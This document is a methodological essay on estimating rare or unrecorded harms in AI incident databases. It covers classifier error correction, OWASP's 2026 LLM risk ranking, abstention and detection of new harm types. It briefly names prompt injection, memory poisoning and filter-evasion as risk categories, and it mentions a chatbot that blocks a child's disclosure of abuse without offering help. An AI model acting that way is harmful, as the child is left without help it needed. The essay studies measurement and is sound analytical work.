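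### False positives in a truly empty category

Suppose a database holds 1,460 incidents and none of them involves a particular harm. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 2% flags 2% of the incidents that don't involve the harm, so it will wrongly flag about 29 incidents (0.02 × 1,460).

Now suppose there are two true cases and the classifier has 80% recall. It finds 1.6 of the two on average and still produces about 29 false flags, so only about one flag in 20 is right. The same classifier looks much better when the harm is common:

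| True cases among 1,460 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 29 | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 29 | 36% |
| 200 | 160 | 25 | 86% |

A team would be badly wrong about harms with two cases or none if it trusted the classifier, as it reasonably might, after measuring precision on a harm with 200 cases.

Statisticians have a standard way to correct counts for known error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models. Specificity is the share of incidents without the harm that the classifier correctly leaves alone, here 98%:

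true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With 31 flags, the formula gives about 2.3 true cases, close to the two in the example. But the number of false flags varies by chance, and in an empty category it would usually fall between 19 and 40. Those two counts give estimates of −13 and +14 cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which is sensible for most purposes. In an empty category, the estimate would then be zero about half the time and positive the other half, even though there are no true cases.

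The formula also needs the classifier's exact specificity, which nobody has. If a team checked the classifier on 500 incidents without the harm and found ten false flags, the actual false-positive rate could be from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The expected number of false flags would then be between 16 and 53, a range too wide to detect two real cases.

Even a better classifier, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would produce about 1.5 false flags in the database alongside the 1.6 correct ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about online platforms, where a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 makes about half of the detections false if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 harmless incidents without a false flag, twice as many as the database holds.

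Running the model three times and taking a majority vote probably wouldn't cut a 2% error rate to about 0.12%, as it would if the errors were independent. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, so if it misclassifies a report once, it will probably do so again.

The first hit in an empty category is therefore more likely to be a mistake than a real case, and a person should read it before anyone publishes it. This takes little work, because 30 reports are only 2% of the database. If all the flags are wrong, the category stays empty, but the classifier may still have missed real cases.

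### Recall without any known cases

Measuring recall means taking incidents known to involve the harm and counting how many the classifier finds. An empty category has no known incidents, so recall would be zero divided by zero. The 80% in the example was an assumption, and checking the flagged incidents could not have produced it.

A classifier that flags nothing is even less informative. The ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied had an automatic gate that was supposed to fail bad conversations. In one batch of 100 it failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Putting a flagged share of zero into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less, however many cases exist. (The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so it never used the judge's scores at all.)

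One substitute is to write synthetic reports of the harm and see how many the classifier catches, which assumes that they resemble real ones. They may well be too easy, since a writer who has just read the definition of "desensitisation" will tend to describe a child becoming desensitised. A real article might mention in its ninth paragraph that a boy no longer reacted to the videos. A result of 45 out of 50 would then show 90% recall for obvious cases but be weak evidence of recall for the others.

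Researchers can also test the classifier on real cases from another source, such as court records or a specialist collection. They have to assume that the other source describes the harm in similar language and defines the category in the same way. If the classifier does badly, it can be hard to tell whether it missed the harm or the other source's editors understood the category differently.

The remaining option is to assume a prior for recall, but an empty category has no data to correct that prior, so the result mostly reflects the assumption.

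People can also sample the records that the classifier did not flag. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, did this for pregnancy, which has no category in any US crash database. They searched all 5,018,079 Texas police crash narratives from 2017 to 2025 for words such as "unborn" and "trimester", which left 6,840 candidates. A decision model confirmed 5,333 of them. They then used the model to check 499,306 randomly chosen narratives that the word search had not selected, and people read every possible miss. Their corrected total was 5,467 crashes.

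This design also avoids the problem with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Only about one in 1,000 of the full set of narratives mentions a pregnancy, so a tiny error in specificity would badly distort the result. Among the 6,840 candidates, 78% do, so the correction works well. Someone studying a rare AI harm could also run a broad word search first and then apply the classifier to the matches. But the random sample has to be large. If a reviewer read 300 of the remaining 1,400 incidents and found no cases, there could still be up to about 14 among the 1,400.

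The model had a recall of 99.9% on the candidates, but Rafe and Das estimated that the narratives mention at most 3.1% of the pregnant drivers one would expect from birth statistics. Police officers wrote about a pregnancy mainly when it mattered at the scene, especially when the driver was injured. Recall measures only how many of the recorded cases a classifier finds, so it can be nearly perfect while the count misses 97% of actual cases.

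### The OWASP study

The most detailed attempt to rank AI risks from machine-labelled incidents comes from computer security. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the most serious risks in software, including one for applications built on large language models. Experts used to rank the risks on that list by vote. For the 2026 edition, the project checked the vote against incident data for the first time. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), written by two of the project's leaders, describes this analysis as exploratory.

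They collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 received a usable label. Of the labeled records, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. The taxonomy had 20 entries: ten risks from the previous list, six new candidates, and four narrower risks that the project had folded into broader ones. Most of the records are advisories and patch notes about software flaws, so many would not count as AIID incidents unless somebody had exploited the flaw.

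Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every record to one of the 20 entries or marked it out of scope. To measure accuracy, the researchers checked 323 of the labels by hand, and one reviewer reviewed 1,200 records to build a gold set of trusted labels.

Precision, the share of records under a heading that belonged there, ranged from 13% to 93%. It was highest for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the text a model reads, and for flaws in the software supply chain. It was lowest for attacks on vector databases, which store text as numbers so that a model can search it. Many of the records wrongly put under that heading were about poisoned training data. The 33% figure for one of the folded-in risks rests on a single checked record, and its 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%.

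Lambros and Wilson then used a measurement-error model, which treats each count as a noisy reading of a true rate. The basic idea is

true incidents ≈ labelled incidents × precision / recall.

If 100 records carry a label with 13% precision, about 13 of them are real. If the classifier finds half of all real cases, the true number is about 26. The full model replaces each of these figures with a range of plausible values and draws from the ranges 16,000 times, which gives a range of possible ranks for each entry. (Lambros and Wilson write at one point that low precision leads to large upward corrections, but precision can only lower a count. Low recall is what raises it.)

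Recall was harder to estimate. Lambros and Wilson could not measure it directly on the AIAAIC records for 16 of the 20 entries, so they used a Beta(1, 101) prior, which has an average of about 1%. Someone with no initial opinion would reach this prior after seeing the classifier miss 100 true cases in a row, but nobody had observed this. The prior alone puts recall between 0.05% and 2.9%, so a single correctly labelled record could represent anything from 34 to about 2,000 incidents. The prior, which they call conservative, is conservative only about the classifier's performance, and it raises the estimated number of incidents.

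Lambros and Wilson also used 46 incidents about AI agents that another OWASP team had collected. The classifier reproduced only 26% of that team's labels. They treat this as modest corroboration, which overstates the agreement.

### Entries with little or no usable data

The model could not properly rank three of the 20 entries: poisoning of data and models, attacks on vector databases, and unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up huge computing costs. Nearly all the records for these entries came from one type of source, so the researchers could not check the rates against the other type. They call the entries "frame-blind" and set their final positions by the expert vote alone, which moved unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth place in the published list.

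For the entries the data could rank, agreement with the experts was weak. It came to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so there may be no real agreement at all. These five entries differed most (1 is the highest rank, with 90% intervals in brackets):

| Entry | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
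| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised use of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Persistent memory poisoning and the exploitation of MCP tool interfaces come closest to being empty categories. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in what an AI agent remembers between sessions. In MCP exploitation, an attacker abuses a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Experts ranked both threats high, but the records contain almost no cases, and the intervals from 6 to 20 show that the data barely constrain either rank. Lambros and Wilson attribute the lack of cases to the threats being new and public reporting not having caught up. That is plausible, but low exposure, poor reporting and misfiling would all produce the same near-zero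 count, and the study has no separate evidence to distinguish between them.

Neither threat has its own entry in the final top ten. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the published list widened prompt injection to include attacks that persist in memory. Future cases of memory poisoning will probably count as prompt injection, so a separate category for them might look empty for years.

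Misinformation has the opposite problem because it shares cases with two other entries, weaponised use (863 records) and attacks that get past safety filters through images, video or audio. A deepfake video with a false political claim fits all three, but the classifier assigns it to only one, so the other two counts miss it. Measuring precision doesn't solve this, since the human reviewer also found these cases hard to place. Misinformation may therefore rank second partly because of how the classifier sorts overlapping cases. Its rank also depends heavily on the AIAAIC records, where nobody had checked precision.

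### A classifier that never answered "out of scope"

The vote by three language models classed 2,394 records, more than a third of the total, as out of scope. These included face recognition errors and biased hiring tools, which are real harms but not security flaws in language models. The production classifier, whose counts the study uses as its baseline for the 2026 ranking, never labeled a record out of scope. About 456 of the 1,200 records in the gold set (38%) were out of scope, and the classifier assigned all of them to named risks. Its recall for "out of scope" was therefore 0%, while one of the other models reached 49%.

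No correction based on the classifier's own counts can fix this. For a label that a classifier never uses, the flagged share is 0, the recall is 0 and the specificity is 1, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0/0. Using all the labels together doesn't help either, because there are 21 unknown true shares (one for each entry and one for "out of scope") but only 20 observed counts, so many sets of true shares would fit the same counts. The missing information has to come from outside the classifier, for example from people reading a random sample.

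Lambros and Wilson accept this limit but argue that it affects the counts and not the order of the list. The production classifier's order correlated at 0.918 with the gold set's, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also tested four other models under rules fixed in advance, and none did better. That test is weaker than it sounds because the four models, which they call "frontier", all date from 2024 or 2025, and three had already taken part in the original vote.

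The gold set has problems too. The reviewer, who was also the project's author, first labelled each of the 1,200 records without seeing the models' answers and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the answers, he overruled the consensus on only 553 records, so he must have switched to the models' answer around 350 times. Some of those changes were surely right, but they made the gold set less independent of the models, which the blind first step was meant to prevent. Lambros and Wilson name the single reviewer as the study's central limitation.

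An overall correlation is also of little use for assessing a single empty category. Adding 20 misclassified records to a risk that has 800 would hardly change its rank, but adding them to an empty category would make it look as if a new problem had been discovered.

### Three parts vote, one part data

The final ranking in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) combines an expert vote with incident data. The researchers put each entry's expert rank and incident rate on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average, then gave the vote a weight of 0.75 and the data 0.25.

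According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus among practitioners, and because one noisy year of incidents should not overturn that consensus. With a quarter of the weight, the incident data can still move an entry when the gap is large, and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list's explanation for the low count is that companies work to block such attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database.

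This "defense effect" is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't test it, and classification errors are another possible explanation. Only 31% of the records labelled as exposure of hidden context, such as a system's secret instructions, belonged there. Lambros and Wilson say the classifier had trouble separating this risk from prompt injection because many attacks involve both. Some of the missing prompt injections may therefore have been labelled as exposure of hidden context.

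Nothing in the data supports a weight of 0.75 over 0.6 or 0.9. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) describes the list as the work of hundreds of experts, but only about 29 people answered the survey that produced the expert ranking. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. If so, a weighted average of the two is hard to interpret as a measure of either.

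For a nearly empty category, the combined score mostly reflects the experts' vote. Suppose a new threat scores 1.2 standard deviations above average in the vote and 0.8 below average in the data. Its combined score is 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7, so it would rank above a well-documented harm that scored 0.6 on both. That ranking may be right for a list meant to warn people early, but readers can't tell from the combined score that the data score rests on almost no cases.

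OWASP's older list for web applications, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), is more open about missing data. The organisers chose eight of the ten categories from test data on more than 2.8 million applications and reserved the other two for a survey of practitioners. They explain that a reliable test for a new weakness can take years to develop and that some weaknesses may never show up in the data. One example is the failure to log attacks and raise an alarm, which they expect always to be underrepresented in the data and which was included through the survey. Readers can see which categories depended on the survey, and they can compare a low count in the test data with the number of applications tested.

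## When a classifier or reviewer should abstain

A person or program sorting incident reports can abstain, which means deliberately not assigning a label or estimate because the evidence doesn't support one. Forced choices lead to recording false cases and missing real ones. Abstaining prevents some of these errors, but only if readers can tell why the person or program abstained.

### Three answers that look alike

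Suppose a newspaper prints this invented report:

> An AI scheduler at a care home skipped the evening medicine round for eleven residents. A doctor examined all eleven the next morning and found no ill effects. The home has switched the scheduler off, but staff say that after two years of relying on it they can no longer plan a round themselves.

The database that receives it has categories for physical injury and financial loss, but none for losing a skill. A reviewer should record three different answers:

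| Harm | What the report contains | Answer to record | Who should see it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury to residents | A doctor looked for it and found none | "No harm of this type", with the sentence that supports it | Nobody, apart from spot checks |
| Financial loss | Nothing about money | "Not enough information", with the missing fact named | A researcher who can look for other reports or ask the home |
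| Staff's loss of skill | A clear description | "Fits no category", with a short description | Whoever maintains the taxonomy |

A database that left all three cells blank would lose the doctor's evidence and the only record of an unnamed harm. More reporting could answer the question about money, but the lost skill needs a new category.

Most reports don't mention most harms, so nobody could follow up every "not enough information". Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a way of choosing which gaps to fill in medical notes. A language model marks each finding as present, absent or unknown and quotes the words that support its answer. Ordinary code then calculates the patient's lowest and highest possible risk scores, and prompts the doctor only for unknowns that could change the decision. On one chest pain scale, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate. If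 a patient has two points and is missing a blood test worth up to two more, the code prompts for the test because the result could move the patient from low to moderate risk. It doesn't prompt for the test if the patient has no points so far, because the patient would be low risk whatever the result.

In 1,200 synthetic cases, this method was as accurate as asking about everything (99.4%) with about half the questions. When the code treated unmentioned findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients were placed in too low a risk group. An incident editor could likewise look for a missing fact only if it might put the first record in an empty category or move an incident to a severity level that somebody acts on.

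### When to accept the likeliest label

Classifiers often give each label a probability. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for how high the top one has to be. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest label, and let a wrong label cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*:

1. Accepting the label leads to an error with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*.
2. Abstaining always costs *c*.
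3. Accepting is cheaper when 1 − *p* < *c*, which means when *p* > 1 − *c*.

If a wrong label does £100 of damage and a person can read the report for £10, the ratio *c* is 0.1 and the classifier should accept only labels with a probability above 0.9. For a yes-or-no question, the classifier abstains when the probability of "yes" is in a middle range. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the classifier answers "yes" above 0.8, "no" below 0.2, and abstains in between.

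The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost *c* vary from case to case. This is useful for empty categories, because wrongly announcing the first case of a harm does more damage than adding one wrong record to 300 others. If the false announcement is 50 times worse than having a person read the report, *c* is 0.02 and the threshold rises to 0.98.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The confidence that language models report can be far off. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), more than 73% of responses came with maximum confidence, although the models were right only 40% to 69% of the time. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let all of the maximum-confidence responses through.

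### Why a new harm can get a confident label

Even a classifier with accurate probabilities can be confidently wrong about a harm that has no category. Suppose a well-informed reader of the care home story thinks there is an 80% chance that the loss of skill fits none of the available labels, a 19% chance that it belongs under psychological harm and a 1% chance that it belongs under another label. A classifier without a "none" option has to divide 100% among the available labels, so it gives psychological harm 0.19/0.20, or 95%. That passes the 0.9 threshold, although the label has only a 19% chance of being right.

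When a classifier gives a label 95%, that is the probability that the label is right, assuming one of the available labels is. This is the right number to use for an ambiguous report. A story that could be about either financial loss or privacy might get 55% and 45%, and the classifier would abstain. But a new harm fits none of the labels, so the assumption is false. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a case in which Chow's rule, which abstains when the highest probability is too low, accepts every item, while the best possible rule rejects them all.

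In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested a decision model called JEV on 762 customer requests, 144 of which matched none of the available topics. JEV was right 78.7% of the time overall and 97.1% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9. In 12 of its 14 errors at that level of confidence, it assigned a topic to a request that matched none.

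The threshold still helped a good deal, since only 12 of the 144 unmatched requests (about 8%) passed it with a confident wrong topic. But that rate is far higher than the 0.3% (two of 618) for requests that did match a topic. JEV also had a "no intent" option, and a classifier without one would probably do worse.

A classifier can use two scores to decide when to abstain. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) treats misclassifying known classes and encountering a new class as separate problems. The rule in *Plugin estimators* combines a score for each and rejects an item when the weighted total exceeds the penalty for rejecting an ordinary case. The new-class score requires testing whether a report belongs to any known type, which is harder than choosing between types.

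An out-of-scope label is simpler, but it needs a careful definition. The classifier in *Agentic Clustering* was supposed to use the label only for text "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". It still mistook "sorry i missed that", a request to repeat something, for an apology and labeled it out of scope. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media, GPT and Grok assigned "Other" to far too many posts that people had sorted into topics such as technology and education. Overusing such a label is still safer than never using it, as happened with the OWASP classifier.

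### Coverage and error

In selective classification, a classifier answers only when its confidence meets a threshold. Its coverage is the share of items it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers the share of answers that are wrong. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) describes an image classifier that made no errors at about 90% coverage but became much less accurate when it had to cover more than 99%.

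Incident reports are likely to be harder to classify than that. In one task, Laskar and colleagues had models choose the outcome of a phone call from 30 labels. With a threshold of 0.9, four of the five best decision models answered 14% to 28% of the calls. The fifth answered 44%, but only 75% of those answers were right. The same threshold can therefore give very different error rates, so a team has to measure the rate on its own records.

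*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, shows what the trade looks like between two current models. On 41 questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained 58.5% of the time and was right in 98.0% of its answers. GPT-6 Sol abstained 8.1% of the time and was right in 77.9%. For every 100 attempts, that gives:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.7 | 0.8 | 58.5 |
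| GPT-6 Sol | 71.6 | 20.3 | 8.1 |

All of these questions had an answer, so every abstention was a missed answer. Astra is still the better choice if an abstention is less than about 39% as bad as an error. If an abstention counts as 0.1 of an error, as in Chow, Astra's total penalty would be about 7, compared with 21 for Sol.

A classifier can have high overall coverage and still abstain on every case of a rare harm. With 95% coverage of 1,460 incidents, it leaves 73 for people to read. If a category has two real cases and both are unusual, both could easily be among the 73, and the category will look empty until someone reads them. Pal and colleagues similarly warn that when a method guarantees an error rate across all cases, most of the errors may fall in situations with few examples. Storing the classifier's second and third choices would partly address this, because an editor could then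 see that a category with no records was the second choice in, say, nine of the unread reports.

### How well language models abstain

The largest test of abstention is probably *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning cut abstention by 24% on average, and models often invented the missing facts. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped. But the 20 models tested included GPT-4o and o1, which are now several generations old.

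*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to incident classification, because the model was given the full case description. Eight models had to decide whether a patient met a clinical threshold or answer "unable to determine". A physician wrote 94 cases and removed information from some of them. With complete information, the models were right 93% to 100% of the time. When the missing facts could have changed the answer, they abstained in only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. About four in five of the errors the physician analysed came from the model filling in a plausible value for something the description left out.

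Asking the models to reason step by step and to abstain when uncertain raised the range to 43–86%. But the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, which reached 86%, fell from 81% to 62% on cases where the remaining facts were sufficient. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such instructions change how often a model abstains more than they improve its judgement of when to abstain.

Newer models do much better on some tasks. *EarthRecord* included 12 questions that the evidence could not settle and put each question to each model three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five. In Vera Zúñiga's study, Claude Opus 5.5 could question a simulated doctor before it decided, and it answered too early in only 0.2% of cases. The rate rose to 2.7% when the doctor sometimes gave wrong or vague replies.

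In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) came to a less favourable result. They put 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research to eight models, once with the right answer on the list and once with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions offered the option to abstain. These are five of the eight models:

| Model | Abstained when the right answer was listed | Abstained when it was missing |
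|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained almost as often when the right answer was listed, so the last column alone makes it look better at noticing a missing answer than it was. However, the models had to know the science, and a model that doesn't know a finding can't notice that it is missing from the list. An incident classifier can read the report, so these figures probably understate how well the same models could do that job. Another limitation is that no expert checked the questions.

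A classifier also has to give the right reason for abstaining, or the report will go to the wrong person. Muhamed and colleagues tested this by damaging passages in six ways, such as removing a key fact or adding a contradiction, and asking more than 30 models from 2025 or earlier either to answer a question or to name the defect. The best model on single documents chose the right reason for refusing 73.0% of the time, and the best on several documents did so 47.4% of the time. GPT-4o rarely missed a defect, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, and its stated reason was right only 54.1% of the time. There seems to be no equivalent test for incident reports, so a team that uses the three answers should check how often its own classifier confuses them.

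### Four tiers of evidence

People who estimate how common a harm is also need a rule for when to stop. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that operators of self-driving cars must file in the US |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | The estimate of chatbot conversations about self-harm |
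| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a face recognition error, if a panel were available |
| 4 | Abstain | No usable range |

An analyst abstains if the experts can't agree or if the top of their plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. A range of 50 to 4,000 cases is acceptable, but 50 to 6,000 is too wide. The rule doesn't work well for a category with no recorded incidents, because an expert may reasonably think that the harm has never happened, and the ratio is undefined when the bottom of the range is zero. An upper limit alone would be more useful there.

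Three of their five worked cases ended as "unclassifiable", meaning that the researchers could not tell whether harm was growing faster than exposure:

- **Cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Recorded data breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most of the sector's cases nobody had recorded the size of the firm. Failed attacks mostly go unreported, so exposure was unknown as well.
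- **Wrongful arrests after face recognition errors.** The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches in total, but nobody counts the searches by state and local police, who do most of this work.
- **Investment scams that use deepfakes.** Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but it was unclear how many involved deepfakes. Exposure was probably rising too, and the researchers could not tell which was rising faster.

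All three decisions look right, but they don't test the rule, because no expert panel gave a range in any of them. For the arrests, Mengesha and colleagues cite the gap of four orders of magnitude between the number of documented cases and the number of federal searches. Those are counts of different things, so the gap is little help in estimating how many wrongful arrests there were.

Their computer model also labels a flat trend "unclassifiable", so a case where good data showed no change in exposure from one year to the next would get the same label as a case with no data. A separate "no change" label would fix this.

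### When people read an abstention as a zero

The main objection to abstaining is that people misuse it. Someone charting a table may plot a blank as zero, and a reviewer who abstains on every hard case never has to defend a decision. *RealFin* (2026) found that some models also chose "none of the above" on financial questions because it was a safe option, and their explanations did not support the choice.

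Mengesha and colleagues reply that even a failed attempt to answer a question can reveal which data are missing. This is convincing for the wrongful arrests, where a legislator can see that police forces would have to report their searches. It is much less convincing when an incident is marked only "unclear", because nobody can act on that label. The usefulness of an abstention depends largely on whether it names the missing fact.

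Forcing an answer is a poor alternative to abstaining, even when it scores better on a crude measure. In Vera Zúñiga's test with the unreliable doctor, treating unknown findings as normal was right in 88.0% of cases and asking about them was right in 87.0%, because each abstention counted as an error. But treating unknown findings as normal put 8.4% of patients in a risk group that was too low, compared with only 0.3% when asking about them.

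Abstaining from an estimate doesn't have to delay a decision. Vera Zúñiga's code can instead assign a patient to the highest risk group that is still possible, though this rates roughly one patient in ten too high when the doctor is unreliable. A regulator could similarly decide in advance to inspect any system whose harms nobody can estimate.

To keep abstentions from turning into zeros, a database can publish every answer next to the count. Here is an invented example for one empty category in a database of 1,460 incidents:

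| Answer | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Harm of this type | 0 |
| Evidence against harm of this type | 25 |
| Not enough information | 1,180 |
| Reviewers disagree | 5 |
| The software returned no answer | 10 |
| Nobody has checked | 240 |

A chart with only the first row would make it look as if 1,460 incidents were free of this harm, when the evidence covers only 25. Incidents with a harm that fits no category belong in a separate list for the whole database, because they don't count for or against any one category.

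Technical failures should be recorded separately from abstentions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, separates "no conclusion", where the model recognised that it lacked information, from cases where an error or a content filter stopped any response. It scores both as wrong but reports how often each occurred. Mengesha and colleagues' tool instead records "indeterminate" both when the model is in doubt and when repeated calls to it fail, so a network fault can be mistaken for a judgement about the evidence.

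Each abstention should also record a date, the missing fact and who could supply it. A team can use Wilcox and colleagues' paired design to test whether reviewers or models are avoiding decisions. The team would take reports with a clear answer, remove the decisive sentence from a copy of each, and mix both versions into the normal work. A reviewer or model that abstains equally often on both versions is not responding to the evidence.

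## Finding new harm types in unsorted records

Reports marked "fits no category" pile up until somebody works out whether they share a harm. The same category can be missing from many taxonomies. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, coded 144 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks. Child abuse appears repeatedly, as material a chatbot must not produce or as something a user must not ask for, but no category covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is abusing them. If the chatbot blocks that message as forbidden content and offers no help, a reviewer has no label for the failure, even though the conversation may still be in the company's logs.

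Software can help people find new types of harm by flagging reports that look unfamiliar or by grouping similar reports so people can look for a pattern.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a report is

Novelty detection scores each report by its distance from the known classes and flags any report that scores above a threshold. To measure distance, a program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Reports of voice-cloning scams then lie close together and apart from reports of car crashes.

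The simplest score is the distance to the centre of the nearest class, but some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose a new report lies 4 units from the centres of both "deepfake scams" and "privacy", while a typical scam report lies 1 unit from its centre and a typical privacy report lies 3. The new report is then a very odd scam but a fairly normal privacy case. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the standard scores listed by Pal and colleagues, adjusts for this spread. Another standard score is the classifier's highest probability, which works badly when the classifier has no "none" option, as in the care home story.

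A team usually sets the threshold using records it has already classified. If it accepts false alarms on 5% of them, it must read about 73 of 1,460 known incidents along with any new ones. The team can't control the number of missed harms in the same way, because nobody has examples of a new harm to test the threshold on.

In open-set recognition, a program must sort reports into known classes and detect any that belong to none of them. A face recognition system has the same task when it must identify the people in its database and reject strangers.

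### A conformal test for new labels

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set includes the right one at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It compares how badly each candidate label fits the new report with how badly the correct labels fitted past reports. Standard versions only offer labels that somebody has already used, so they always miss a new one. In an example from Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, there are 100 past records and an even chance that the next label is new, so sets meant to include the right label 90% of the time can include it at most 50% of the time.

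Their solution is to add a "joker" that stands for every label not yet seen. In a slightly simplified form, the method works like this:

1. Choose a total error rate, such as 10%. Assign a part of it, *a*, to leaving out the joker when the label is new, and the rest to leaving out the right known label.
2. Train a program on the records whose type appears at least twice, so that it can score how familiar any report looks.
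3. Take the types that have only one record. Count how many of those records look at least as familiar as the new report, and call this number *k*.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of past records.
5. Leave the joker out if *p* is at most *a*. Otherwise include it.
6. Add the known labels that a standard conformal method accepts at the remaining error rate.

This works because a report of a new type would be the only record of its type. It should therefore look like the other single records, and its familiarity rank among them is random. Without the familiarity scores, *p* would be almost the same as the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass.

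The guarantee holds for any classifier if the team divides the error rate before looking at the data and the records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. AI incidents probably aren't exchangeable, since AI agents made some harms possible that earlier records could not contain.

The guarantee is also an average over all reports, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for new harms. In the invented database of 1,460 incidents, 20 types have a single record, so *p* cannot exceed 21/1,461, or 1.44%. If a team sets *a* at 1.5%, the joker never appears and the method misses every new harm. The 90% guarantee still holds because new harms make up so few of the reports. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, the best-performing version of the method always left the joker out when new labels were rarest.

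A team should therefore choose *a* based on the share of new harms it is willing to miss. To miss no more than one in ten here, it would have to set *a* to about 0.14%. The method would then leave the joker out only if at most one of the 20 single records looked as familiar as the new report. Unless the familiarity score is good, many ordinary reports will fail that test and a person will have to read them.

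Xie and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80%. The method stayed close to the target with 2,000 to 6,000 reference photographs, while the standard method fell short with the smaller collections because many of the people weren't in them. The best-performing version uses the data to choose how to divide the error rate, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply to it.

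### Moderation models and hidden categories

Researchers can simulate a new type of harm by leaving a known one out of a taxonomy. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed half the categories from each of several safety taxonomies and gave models harmful texts and images. The models had to decide whether each item fitted any remaining category and, if not, suggest a name for the missing one.

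On the first task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores between 15 and 43, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4o-mini between 32 and 57. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100. Both models tended to force items into the remaining categories. ProGuard, a smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, scored between 57 and 68. These scores are less impressive than they look because, if half the items belonged to hidden categories, a model that called every item new would score 67, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The general models are also old, and the contact centre tests showed that newer ones are much better at rejecting a list of wrong labels.

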